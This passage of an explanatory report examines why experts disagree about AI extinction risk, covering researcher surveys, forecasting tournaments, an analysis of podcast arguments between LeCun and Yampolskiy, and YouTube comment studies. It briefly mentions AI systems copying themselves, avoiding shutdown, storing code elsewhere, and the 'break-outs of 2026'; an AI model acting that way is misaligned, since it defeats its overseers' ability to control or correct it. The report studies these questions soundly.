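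Ahmed's example is biological weapons. She says instructions for making them have long been on the internet, but people lack a laboratory and materials. A law against AI-assisted weapons might therefore prevent something that would never have happened, while legislators put off work on problems whose solutions they could test. She was speaking in 2024, about much weaker models than today's, so her factual claims need checking against newer ones. Such a law would take up legislators' time even if the risk were real, though that time would then be easier to justify.

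The hypothesis's weakest point is its assumption that attention to one risk must reduce attention to another. Some people who worry about extinction dispute that their cause gets more than its share of attention, and a frightening story about AI might make voters more interested in regulating it generally. Both sides also support many of the same policies, so a law that one wants may help the other. Experiments have since tested whether extinction messages make individual readers care less about present harms, but they can't show how a Senate committee divides its time.

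### The ideologies behind the warnings

In a 2024 paper, Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres criticize what they call the TESCREAL bundle, which stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. These movements are distinct but overlap, and several look forward to using technology to transform or surpass the human species. Torres, who spent ten years among them and worked on AI safety, told Hendrix that profit explains only part of why companies are trying to build human-level AI. In Torres's account, the movements taught that superintelligence would bring either utopia or destruction, and were the source of both the warnings about AI and the race to build it. Torres says founders of DeepMind came to the idea of building it through these movements.

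Torres also warns that these writers use familiar words in unfamiliar ways. Some count our technologically altered descendants as "humanity", so *Homo sapiens* could disappear without "human extinction" occurring. An expert's estimate of the risk of extinction in this sense will be too low for a listener who cares about our own species, because it leaves out futures in which something else replaces us. Some would also call it an existential catastrophe if humanity survived but never reached the hoped-for utopia, so an estimate of that risk may be too high for a listener who would be content with ordinary human life continuing. Yudkowsky and Soares avoid this ambiguity by saying that everyone on Earth would die.

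Safety researchers reply that the acronym TESCREAL lumps together distinct ideas, and that preventing a catastrophe is worthwhile whatever else the people trying to prevent it believe. Torres accepts that many employees of AI companies reject the utopian vision or have never noticed their connection to it. The history of these ideas may well explain why people began discussing superintelligence in the 2000s, before there was much AI progress to see, but whether engineers can control the systems they are building now depends on the systems themselves.

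Bristow and colleagues object to dividing everyone into two camps. People also disagree about whether AI will soon do most paid work, whether companies should publish their models for anyone to use, and whether a race to build the best system is inevitable. Someone's answer to one of these questions doesn't reliably predict their answers to the others. The two-camp picture also leaves out security specialists, people outside rich countries, and "e/acc", a movement that wants AI to develop faster. Fear of uncontrollable AI crosses party lines. If a broadcaster invites one guest from each camp, its audience may conclude that anyone who worries about extinction doesn't care about biased policing software, even though many people worry about both.

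### Explaining opponents by their motives

Each side thinks the other is mistaken and has explanations for how it came to its views. Critics of extinction talk say it helps companies make their products sound powerful, recruit staff and attract investors. They suspect that wealthy people fixate on extinction because it is the one harm from AI that would reach them too. Ahmed thinks many safety researchers see themselves as heroes in a story about saving the world, and notes that the job may pay $400,000 a year. She also thinks they are less interdisciplinary than they seem and tend to pick out convenient pieces of philosophy and geopolitics.

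Those who fear extinction question their critics' motives in turn. Some describe the critics' complaints as a fight over status, or dismiss biased algorithms as a political "pet issue". They also accuse critics of not keeping up with the technology, and say that people who call a language model "spicy autocorrect" haven't seriously asked whether it could become the basis of a machine that acts by itself. The media also have an interest in alarming stories, which attract readers, and Bristow and colleagues cite a widespread tendency to see pessimists as intelligent and optimists as naive.

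Some of these explanations are probably true, but a novice can use them only to decide how far to trust somebody's word. The expert in the earlier example would endorse a claim with probability 0.8 if it were true and 0.4 if it were false, so her endorsement raised a listener's estimate from 10 to 18 percent. If the listener learns that she profits from the claim, he might raise the second probability to 0.7. The ratio of the two probabilities then falls from 2 to about 1.1, and her endorsement raises his estimate only from 10 to 11 percent. If she would endorse the claim whether or not it were true, his estimate stays at 10 percent, and her motive gives him no reason to go lower.

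A speaker's motive also does not affect an argument or a test result that other people can check. Both sides can suggest a discreditable motive for nearly anyone, so a listener who relied on motives alone would end up believing almost nobody. Dated predictions are more useful than motives, and some can soon be checked. Ahmed said in 2024 that she was curious how people who expected disaster or utopia within three to five years would explain themselves afterwards. Those periods end between 2027 and 2029.

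### Attempts to broaden the field and tighten its standards

Some people who take extinction risk seriously agree with parts of the criticism. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that researchers who built their own intellectual world avoided academia's problems but may have lost some of its strengths. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, written after a violent attack that the campaign group PauseAI condemned, argues that technical insiders warned of the danger before building a coalition that could turn the public's fear and anger into politics. A broader movement would have more political power and perhaps more kinds of knowledge.

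Others want to change what the field includes. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider defining AI safety simply as any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. Work on biased hiring software and work on superintelligence would both qualify. They point out that this definition conflicts with how many safety researchers and organisations talk about their field.

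Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) make a similar case in *AI Safety for Everyone*, a review of 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed. Of their eight categories of concern, the most common was noise and outliers, meaning unusual or corrupted data that causes a system to make mistakes. The least common was undesirable behaviour, which includes research on whether a machine would let people correct it. They argue that equating AI safety with preventing extinction may drive away useful researchers and lead people who doubt forecasts of extinction to resist safety measures in general.

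Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's findings are compatible with those of Ahmed and her colleagues, because the two teams looked in different places. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched academic databases for words such as "safe" and "robust", which engineers use about all sorts of software, and they left out LessWrong and similar forums. They show that much safety research has little to do with extinction, but not that the people who warn of extinction on podcasts are as varied as the researchers.

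Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes stricter standards for AI safety research. Most AI researchers try to show that a system can do something, whereas safety researchers need to show that it will not do something, even when someone is trying to make it. Navaie argues that this requires stronger evidence and sets out eight principles, including independent verification and a careful account of what remains uncertain. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, nine discussed their limitations or remaining risks, but none cited an independent replication, outside audit or external test of its main claim. With only ten papers, the true share with such a check could still be as high as 28 percent. Navaie also coded all the papers alone, and had a reason to find few independent checks because the paper argues for more of them. A study of at least 30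 papers, with a second coder, is under way.

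## What AI experts say and why they disagree

Surveys can reach experts who never appear on a podcast or sign an open letter. The best-known series comes from the research group AI Impacts. Its lead researcher, Katja Grace, writes in the group's *FAQ* that she ran the surveys in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024.

### From 5 percent to 10 percent

For the 2023 survey reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues invited about 20,000 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals, and 2,778 took part, roughly one in seven. They asked about extinction in several ways. One question, quoted in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), was about the probability that advances in AI will wipe out humanity or leave it disempowered in a "similarly permanent and severe" way. The 1,321 people who answered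 that question gave a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent.

The mean is higher than the median because a minority gave very high answers. For example, if five people answer 0, 1, 5, 15 and 60 percent, the median is 5 percent and the mean is 16.2 percent. An official who considers every respondent equally likely to be right should use the mean. But a few careless answers can distort the mean while hardly affecting the median.

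AI Impacts put the question to researchers again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. The figures here come from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio. The team wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 responses (10 percent) and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. The median estimate of the risk was now 10 percent and the mean 18.3 percent. Across three versions of the question, 51 percent of respondents put the risk at 10 percent or more, and 26 percent put it at 25 percent or more.

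The median doubled from 5 to 10, but the mean rose by only about two points. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a few changed answers can move the median that far. Only 51 percent answered 10 or above, so the median probably barely reached 10. The mean is a better guide here, and it suggests that researchers had become slightly more worried.

Of the 1,489 published AI researchers who answered the survey, 51 percent, or about 760, put the risk at 10 percent or more. Nine in ten of those invited did not reply, so the result doesn't show that half the field holds this view. But even if everyone who didn't reply thinks the risk is zero, 760 researchers are too many to call a fringe. AI Impacts also thinks the sample has too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less. Everyone answered before the break-outs of 2026, so opinion may have changed since.

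### Dietterich's objection and the reply

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 survey after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that many of them came from an "AI-doomer" perspective. For some questions, respondents had to assume that people will eventually build a machine that outperforms humans at every task, which not every researcher accepts. He thinks almost any answer to such a question could support an alarming headline. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it, partly because the questions did not specify how AI would cause extinction.

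Grace replied that it matters whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should ask them. Critics also pointed out that AI Impacts had received money from funders linked to effective altruism. She answered that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against expecting extinction, and that her colleagues' beliefs vary more than people think.

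Dietterich's point about assumptions does not apply to the question with the 5 percent median, because respondents could factor in their doubts that anyone will build such a machine. But wording does affect the answers. In 2023 AI Impacts asked a separate group about extinction or disempowerment caused by humans' inability to control advanced AI, and the median was 10 percent. That outcome is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction, so it cannot be more likely than all of them together. Mentioning loss of control probably made it easier to imagine.

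The effect is even larger for questions about dates. In the 2024 survey, researchers gave a 50 percent chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When AI Impacts asked about all occupations becoming fully automatable, the equivalent date was 2098. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that the gap was more than 69 years in the previous survey. The different definitions may explain some of the gap, but a difference of half a century suggests that many respondents had no settled forecast.

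Dietterich also doubts that most respondents analyze the risk carefully, and they don't have to give reasons for their answers. Rewording the questions wouldn't fix that. The surveys can still show that many researchers don't dismiss the risk, which is mainly what Grace says she wants to know, but a median answer of 5 or 10 percent doesn't measure the risk itself.

The objections about who answered are harder to settle. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, ignored her invitation and suspects that junior people with less email are more likely to respond. The peer-reviewed version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* found that most groups responded at similar rates. This is reassuring about the characteristics the team could check, but it can't rule out that people stayed away because, like Dietterich, they disliked the questions.

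### How 3 percent can also be right

For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London wrote to 99,516 authors of AI papers in the summer of 2024. The reported response rate of 7.6 percent includes everyone who started the survey; 5.3 percent finished it. The team analysed 4,260 responses. Respondents answered the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" in their own words, and the researchers sorted 3,718 answers into categories. Malicious use was the most common, at 10.6 percent, followed by misuse, misinformation and jobs. Existential risk accounted for 3.4 percent.

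This does not contradict AI Impacts' median of 5 percent, because the two percentages measure different things. The median is a probability given by a researcher in the middle of the group, while the 3.4 percent is a share of researchers, none of whom had to state a probability in the London survey. Suppose every researcher thought extinction had a 10 percent chance of happening, but was certain that AI would spread misinformation and worried about that more. AI Impacts would report a median of 10 percent, and O'Donovan's team would report that nobody's main worry was existential risk.

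In the AI Impacts survey that gave a median of 10 percent, 83 percent of respondents had substantial or extreme concern about AI making false information easier to spread, according to Portfolio. Only 46 percent had that level of concern about a powerful AI with badly chosen goals. Someone can think a catastrophe is quite possible and still worry more about a harm that seems almost certain.

The 3.4 percent also depends on how the team categorized the answers. It counted "alignment and control" (4.0 percent) and "disempowerment" (1.0 percent) separately, although AI Impacts' question covers disempowerment and the fear of losing control is central to the argument for extinction risk. Together the three categories make up at most 8.4 percent, since an answer could belong to more than one. Some people who wrote about malicious use may also have been thinking of an engineered pathogen, but most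 researchers still named something else.

O'Donovan and colleagues criticise AI Impacts for treating researchers as if they had special access to the future, which hides how uncertain the researchers are. An open question avoids suggesting an answer and is better for finding out what researchers want others to discuss. But their own data cast doubt on their further conclusion that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology" rather than as a potential superintelligence. In their survey, 51 percent agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that can match people at most mental work, is inevitable. Among those who agreed, 5 percent worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1 percent of those who did not.

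### Newer surveys and looser definitions

Other surveys ask about "catastrophe", which can mean something much less severe than extinction. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks in a Delphi study, in which participants answer over several rounds and can revise their views after seeing the group's. They judged that, if nothing changes, 18 of the risks each have more than a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. A series of cyberattacks could cost $100 billion without killing anyone, so these results provide little evidence about the risk of extinction.

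The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, also runs a regular panel of AI experts. In 2026 it asked them about an AI catastrophe that kills at least 10 percent of the world's population, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*. Experts could consider this much more likely than extinction, because it leaves up to 90 percent of people alive. Readers can easily mistake what a percentage from such a panel means. The Institute had earlier asked the same panel what share of its members would say, in 2030, that AI had progressed rapidly. The average answer was 23 percent, which the Institute at first presented as the probability of rapid progress. It corrected this after a critic noticed, according to a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

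The technology site Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026, a month after Coxon resigned. More than four in ten put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 10 percent or more, and 37.9 percent thought malicious use would be the main danger over the next ten years, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*. Nearly 40 percent wanted to slow the development of the most powerful models, and another 15.7 percent wanted a temporary halt. In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) takes the survey as a sign that unease has spread beyond a small group of campaigners.

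In AI Impacts' survey of December 2024, only 34 percent preferred a slower pace, while another 34 percent preferred a faster one. But AI Impacts asked which pace would make researchers most optimistic about the next five years, not what they want developers to do. The Cybernews sample is also so small that, even if it were random, a share of 55 percent would have a margin of error of about 10 points either way.

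Company insiders give higher numbers in interviews. Palisade Research, a non-profit, published videos of 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who worked for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about 50 percent, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10 percent or more. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Palisade admits that it approached people through its own contacts, that those with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview, and that safety teams are over-represented. The interviews are useful for the reasons the interviewees give, but a listener can't infer from them what most employees think.

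### Tools and agents

Field surveyed 111 people to examine why estimates differ. Those who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to expect future systems to have no goals of their own, to think people could turn off a misbehaving one, and to consider talk of catastrophe overstated. Others saw it as an agent that might become uncontrollable, with an unintended drive to preserve itself. Many held a mixture of these views. For example, 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43 percent agreed that people generally overstate those risks, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both.

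The respondents who were least worried were also the least familiar with AI safety concepts. Of all respondents, 63 percent had never heard of instrumental convergence, the second step in the usual argument for extinction risk, or knew only its name. Field concludes that safety researchers should explain their basic concepts better. That would help people accept or reject the actual argument. But the correlation does not show that learning the concepts makes people worry, because people who already worry have more reason to read about them than people who dismiss the risk.

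His comparison of professions is also weak, because only about 9 percent of respondents (roughly ten people) were safety researchers, and most came from the fellowship he took part in. They strongly rejected the idea that people can always switch AI off, but so few people from one community can't represent safety researchers as a whole.

### Does long exchange narrow the gap?

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to test whether a long discussion would bring experts closer together, as it should if they disagree because they haven't heard one another's arguments. It recruited 80 experts on AI and other global risks and 89 "superforecasters", people with excellent records at predicting events such as elections. From June to October, they made forecasts alone, argued in teams, and revised their estimates. The discussion did little to bring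 the two groups together. At the end, the median AI expert put the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent.

Perhaps the participants had too many questions to cover, since the tournament also dealt with nuclear war and pandemics. In 2023 the Institute therefore held an eight-week discussion of AI alone between 11 people who were worried about it and 11 who were sceptical. It encouraged them to understand each other's views and look for the source of their disagreement, a method called adversarial collaboration. The worried group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 percent, and the sceptics' rose from 0.1 to 0.12 percent. The worried group's estimate was still about 170 times as high as the sceptics', down from 250 times.

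The Institute picked people because they disagreed, so the result may not apply to experts with less firm opinions. But it makes it unlikely that these two groups disagree because they don't know each other's arguments. They agreed on some events that would change their minds, such as an independent evaluator finding that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Such agreements help outsiders because they commit both sides before the evidence arrives.

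The superforecasters' track records, which might lead a novice to prefer them, cover events only a few months or years away, and the superforecasters did badly on some questions about AI progress. In 2022 they gave a 2.3 percent chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while the tournament's experts gave 8.6 percent. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced such a result in July 2025. By Bayes' rule, this one event favours the experts by nearly 4 to 1 as forecasters of AI mathematics, but by much less as forecasters of extinction.

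### What podcast guests disagree about

Many AI experts have explained their reasoning in public. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) uses interviews from the Lex Fridman Podcast, which often last two or three hours. The September 2026 version covers episodes released between April 2018 and March 2026. It breaks each guest's case about AI into a conclusion and its supporting premises, and classifies every premise as one of five types. The table gives examples from the debate on existential risk.

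| Type of premise | What it claims | Example | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | Something is or was so | Verifying software never gives complete certainty (Yampolskiy) | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Forecast | Something will happen | Superintelligence will emerge gradually (LeCun) | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Causal | One thing leads to another | Good AI systems can stop rogue ones (LeCun) | 28.6% | 40.1% |
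| Evaluative | Something is good or bad, or meets a standard | Extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof (the investor Marc Andreessen) | 16.6% | 11.1% |
| Definitional | What a word covers | Untestable claims are religious speculation, not science (Andreessen) | about 5% | about 4% |

Language models extracted the arguments, first summarising what each guest had said about AI's risks and effects. DeepSeek and Claude then separately listed the conclusions and premises, including unstated premises, and GPT-4.1 compared their lists and produced a final version. This gave 1,943 conclusions. Of the 209 that concerned existential risk, 106 were pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral.

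Pairing each of the 87 optimistic conclusions with each of the 106 pessimistic ones gives 9,222 pairs. The researchers dropped 40 in which both conclusions came from the same person, then used the models to classify whether one speaker could consistently hold both conclusions in each remaining pair. The models classified 7,526 of the 9,182 pairs, or 82 percent, as incompatible. The figure was 37 percent for AI's effect on jobs and 26 percent for its effect on human relationships, where many apparent opponents were making different points that could both be true.

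The models searched each contradictory pair for premises that clashed, and labeled a clash a root if it did not depend on another clash. For example, if two people disagree about whether a bridge will hold only because they disagree about the strength of its steel, the disagreement about the steel is the root. The researchers then compared the types of clash with the types of premise the speakers had used. If 40 percent of the premises in a pair were factual and every premise was equally likely to clash, about 40 percent of the clashes should be factual.

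As the table shows, the speakers disagreed far more about forecasts and causes than this would predict, and less about facts and values. Koçak and colleagues also grouped the causal arguments. Pessimists most often argued that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would leave no place for humans, or that the technology would outpace oversight. Optimists answered that there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence, and that machines designed by people won't have the drives that evolution gave animals. This split closely resembles Field's division between agents and tools, though he used a questionnaire and a different group of people.

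To check the extraction, two doctoral students worked through 30 randomly chosen summaries themselves and then reviewed what the models had produced from them. In November 2025, at least one student was only partly satisfied with 11 of 109 chains of reasoning. After the researchers improved the system, both students fully accepted 196 of 200 chains, and neither found anything invented. This is good evidence that the extraction works, though it would be stronger if the second check had used 30 new summaries. The students did not check the models' judgements about which conclusions contradict each other or which premises conflict, and the main finding depends on those judgements.

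One might also object that people rarely state their values, so an analysis of what they say will miss conflicts over values. The researchers reply that their models recovered unstated premises, including 42.5 percent of the evaluative ones. They add that the Forecasting Research Institute's collaboration, which gave people months to bring out hidden values, also found that they disagreed mainly about forecasts and causes.

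This is a fair reply about whether extinction is likely, since nearly everyone agrees that it would be bad. It is less convincing about what to do, because people who accept the same forecast can still disagree over values. The researchers also admit that their five types do not separate disputes about the world from disputes about what counts as good evidence. Andreessen's complaint that the extinction argument is untestable is partly about what counts as good evidence, so more forecasts from his opponents might not satisfy him.

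### LeCun and Yampolskiy, premise by premise

LeCun concludes that people overstate catastrophic risks from AI and can manage them through gradual development and countermeasures. He expects systems as clever as a cat before any as clever as a person, which gives engineers time to add safeguards at each stage. He compares this with the turbojet, which became safe through decades of refinement without anyone first discovering a general principle of safety. He also argues that many groups will build AI at once, so good systems can oppose rogue ones. Evolution gave social animals a desire to dominate, and he sees no strong reason for anyone to build it into machines.

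Yampolskiy concludes that nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence. He likens the attempt to building a perpetual motion machine. Permanent control, he argues, would require the most complex software ever written to run without a single error for a century or more, while it learns, modifies itself and deals with hostile people. Checking the code can't provide complete certainty, and a system that modifies itself could store parts of its code elsewhere. People would also have no chance to correct a mistake that caused extinction.

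The models found seven clashes between them and identified three as roots:

- Will AI improve gradually enough for safeguards to keep up? This is a forecast, and the other four clashes, such as whether engineers can reliably build in obedience, all depend on it.
- Can good AI systems contain the damage that a rogue one causes? This is a causal question.
- Does the history of countermeasures to new technology apply to a risk that allows no second chance? The models classed this as factual.

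This is much easier to investigate than a contrast between 99 percent and zero. Researchers can measure how quickly capabilities improve and test whether one AI system can reliably detect another's misbehaviour. The break-outs of 2026 also provide some evidence. People recovered from them, as LeCun would expect, but those early recoveries don't show that people will recover from a failure by a much stronger system.

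The example also raises a doubt about the 82 percent. One person could believe both LeCun's claim that the risk is manageable and Yampolskiy's claim that nobody can guarantee permanent safety. Suppose AI has a 0.1 percent chance of causing extinction each year. Humanity would have a 90 percent chance of surviving a century (0.999¹⁰⁰) but only a 37 percent chance of surviving a thousand years (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). Someone thinking about the next few decades might call that risk manageable, while someone who wants a permanent guarantee would call it hopeless. LeCun and Yampolskiy do disagree, as their estimates show, but the two conclusions the models compared do not strictly contradict each other. If the models made the same mistake elsewhere, the 82 percent is too high.

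### Who is missing from one podcast

Fridman tends to choose prominent guests who can talk for hours in English about science and technology. The counts of 106 pessimistic and 87 optimistic conclusions therefore can't show how experts as a whole divide. Some guests also contributed several conclusions. The researchers allowed for this in their margins of error, but that doesn't make up for the missing views of people Fridman never invited. Long interviews don't suit an engineer who thinks extinction unlikely and has nothing further to say about it, though a survey of thousands could easily include her.

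The choice of guests could affect the reasons for disagreement as well as the numbers. Philosophers, labour organisers or officials from poorer countries might have disagreed more about values, such as who may impose a risk on everyone else. The finding that disputes about existential risk are mostly about forecasts and causes applies to the sort of guests this podcast invites. Repeating the analysis on parliamentary hearings would be worthwhile.

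The interviews also span eight years. The researchers paired conclusions from any two episodes, so they could pair an optimist interviewed in 2018 with a pessimist interviewed in 2026. If the optimist had said superintelligence was far away, the models would record a disagreement about forecasts, even if he had changed his mind by 2026.

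## Online videos and comment sections

Guests on Fridman's podcast get two or three hours to set out their premises. A typical YouTube video lasts five to thirty minutes and has to compete for clicks, and anyone can reply underneath. Researchers study the videos to learn what people hear about AI, and the comments to learn what they think of it. Campaigners focus more on the number of views, which they can compare with what they spent.

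### What the videos tell viewers

Public attention to AI reached a temporary peak in 2018, well before ChatGPT. In *Rage against the machine?*, Schwarz and Unselt (2024) analysed easily accessible YouTube videos from that year. They looked at threat, the harm to society that a video attributes to AI, and efficacy, whether society can do anything about that harm. Both matter because people may feel helpless and stop listening if they hear only about a danger, and may see no need for remedies if they haven't heard about the danger.

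Schwarz and Unselt found four recurring frames in the videos, which stressed the threat, stressed efficacy, gave a balanced account or presented no threat. The balanced and no-threat frames were the most common. Most of these videos told positive or neutral stories, which the researchers judged inadequate on both the risks and what society should do about them. Someone who picked a video at random was therefore more likely to hear too little about risk than to hear a prediction of doom. But the researchers' judgement depends on a standard of good risk communication, and a viewer who thinks the risks are small would find the no-threat videos accurate.

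Omeonga wa Kayembe (2025), in *Exploring Societal Concerns and Perceptions of AI*, examined 157 more recent videos in English. The psychologist searched YouTube for "AI", kept videos of at least five minutes about its effect on people's lives, and ranked them by views, likes, comments and subscribers. The top videos fell under eleven themes, some under more than one. The most common theme was advances in AI (43 videos), followed by ethical and existential risks (23). Fewer videos covered misinformation (10), privacy (6) or jobs (6).

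Only two of those 23 videos also appear under control and regulation. This looks like the same gap between threat and response that Schwarz and Unselt found. But the analysis covered only titles and descriptions, and a video can discuss regulation at length without mentioning it in either. The 23 videos' theme also combines extinction with ordinary ethical problems, so there is no separate count for extinction. Omeonga wa Kayembe avoided videos on distressing subjects such as autonomous weapons, which may have excluded some of the more alarming ones.

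Titles are also a doubtful guide to public opinion, because creators write them to attract viewers. Descriptions contain advertising too, which is probably why an unnamed smartphone company appears 38 times among the keywords, more often than the word "future". The attempt to link keywords to popularity is even weaker. With 2,001 different keywords, a conventional 5 percent significance test would flag about 100 even if none had any real connection with popularity. Several keywords associated with high view counts, such as "lego", "flipbooks" and "monopoly", seem to come from just one or two successful videos.

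### What people write underneath

In an analysis of 93,729 comments on 20 popular videos from 2021, fear of AI superiority made up 27.2 percent. A person can fear that machines will outdo us without expecting them to kill us, so the share who feared extinction may have been much smaller.

Mahmoud, Kumar and Spyropoulou (2025), in *Identifying the Public's Beliefs about Generative Artificial Intelligence*, studied comments on 44 videos about ChatGPT and similar systems, posted between December 2022 and February 2024. They chose popular videos from outlets such as the BBC, CNBC and TED, some featuring Altman or Hinton. Two researchers independently sorted the comments into themes and arrived at six, including AI as an existential threat. The others were jobs, AI's power to solve big problems, its lack of creativity and feeling, misinformation, and surveillance.

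To check that the two coders were applying the same labels, the team used Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of comments on which the coders agreed, and pₑ is the share on which they would have agreed by chance. Their kappa was 0.824. If they would have agreed on 20 percent of the comments by chance, they actually agreed on about 86 percent of them.

Coders can agree on a label that covers very different things. The existential theme includes comments about the Terminator films, a worry that people will replace God with AI, and a complaint that its developers will "destroy the beauty of humanity". Jokes are also hard to code. One commenter, posing as an AI, wrote, "When I take over, I will be for People and Planet." Mahmoud and colleagues put this under hopes that AI will solve big problems and read it as a proposal for environmental conservation, but it could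 just as easily be a joke about machines taking over.

A program then scored 70 percent of the comments as negative, 28 percent as positive and 2 percent as neutral. Another program looked for emotions. Joy was the most common at 28 percent, followed by anger (23 percent), disgust (17 percent), sadness (10 percent) and fear (9 percent). People can write about superior machines angrily or cheerfully without sounding afraid, so the 9 percent is consistent with the 27.2 percent from the earlier analysis.

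Other researchers have found much more positive comments. Tu and Zhao (2026), in *Understanding Public Perceptions of Generative AI*, found mostly positive sentiment in over 65,000 YouTube comments. Shekhar and Mitonga-Monga (2026), in *A bridge, not a destination*, found the same under ten videos about AI and mental health. But Appiah and Htait (2025), in *AI in the Public Eye*, found three times as many negative posts as positive ones on Twitter, YouTube and Reddit between 2017 and 2024.

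| Study | Texts | Scoring tool | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahmoud and colleagues | 21,817 comments on 44 videos about generative AI | DistilBERT | 28% | 70% |
| Appiah and Htait | 133,004 posts on three platforms | RoBERTa | 15% | 46% |
| Tu and Zhao | Over 65,000 YouTube comments on generative AI | VADER | Majority | Minority |
| Shekhar and Mitonga-Monga | 7,949 comments on ten videos about AI and mental health | VADER | 58% | 25% |

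### How a program reads a comment

The two studies that found mostly positive comments both used VADER, which works from a dictionary. People have rated thousands of words in advance from very negative to very positive. The program adds up the ratings of the words in a comment, with adjustments for things like "not" and exclamation marks, and converts the total s into a score between −1 and 1:

score = s / √(s² + 15)

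By convention, a score of 0.05 or higher counts as positive. A single word with a rating of 1 gives a score of 0.25, so one mildly pleasant word is enough if nothing else in the comment has a rating. VADER's dictionary rates "intelligence" as positive, so a comment that spells out "artificial intelligence" gets a point or two for that word alone, and "Artificial intelligence will replace us" can count as positive.

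DistilBERT and RoBERTa are language models that learn from examples instead of looking words up. They can take account of word order and context, but they also pick up quirks of those examples. Mahmoud and colleagues used a version of DistilBERT trained on sentences from film reviews, each labelled positive or negative. A model trained on only two labels tends to classify questions and plain statements of fact as one or the other, which probably explains why it found only 2 percent of comments neutral, compared with 39 percent in Appiah and Htait's study. The first study classified 70 percent of all its texts as negative and the second 46 percent, but the shares are much closer, at 71 and 76 percent, when neutral texts are left out.

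VADER may make commenters look happier about AI than they are, or the results may differ because the studies sampled different videos. Someone who watches a video about AI and mental health may be hoping for help, while someone who watches Hinton on the news may be watching because he is alarming. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to run both kinds of tool on the same comments and compare the results with human readings.

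The choice of forums alone can determine whether a study finds online sentiment about AI to be positive or negative. *Excitements and Concerns in the Post-ChatGPT Era* (2023) reports positive sentiment overall in discussions on Reddit, a site divided into forums by subject. But negative comments outnumbered positive ones in several forums, including those for technology, the future, and readers of the blog Slate Star Codex, which has close ties to the rationalist community.

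The share of negative comments also depends on when they were posted. In Mahmoud and colleagues' data, it rose from 43 percent in January 2023 to 73 percent in March. New videos attracting different commenters is a more likely explanation than people changing their minds, though some may have. The team had also removed every comment shorter than 50 characters, nearly a third of those that remained after the earlier cleaning. That would exclude both "Great video, thanks!" and "We're all doomed", so we can't tell whether it raised or lowered the negative share.

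Topic modelling identifies what people are writing about. Appiah and Htait used latent Dirichlet allocation, which treats each text as a mixture of topics and each topic as a set of words that tend to appear together. If "robot", "smarter", "control" and "humans" often appear in the same comment, they become a topic, and a researcher reads the list of words and names the topic. Appiah and Htait got 20 topics. Tu and Zhao got 30 using Top2Vec, which places similar comments close together on a kind of map and treats each dense cluster as a topic.

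Neither method is designed to detect whether a commenter agrees with an idea. "Smarter robots will control humans" and "Robots will never be smart enough to control humans" would probably end up in the same topic, although the second commenter isn't worried. If the researcher names that topic "fear of AI", both comments count as fear.

*The Digital Construction of Artificial Intelligence as a Crime Threat* (2026) classifies 173 comments on a single video about whether AI can commit crimes. The summary lists 30 comments, or 29 percent, as treating AI as a threat, but 30 is only 17 percent of 173. The 29 percent fits the 50 comments that played the panic down. More than half of those 50 used humour, and only three offered a reasoned argument. A viewer reading them would have learned that other people joked about the threat, but hardly anything about whether it was real.

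### Why commenters are not the public

Very few viewers comment. The most popular video in Mahmoud and colleagues' sample had 6.4 million views, and no video in the sample had more than 6,958 comments, so the most popular one had at most one comment for every 920 views. Its commenters had either chosen the video themselves or been shown it by YouTube's recommendation system, and then felt strongly enough to write. Some probably wrote several times. Channel owners can delete comments they dislike, and researchers usually don't know commenters' ages or countries.

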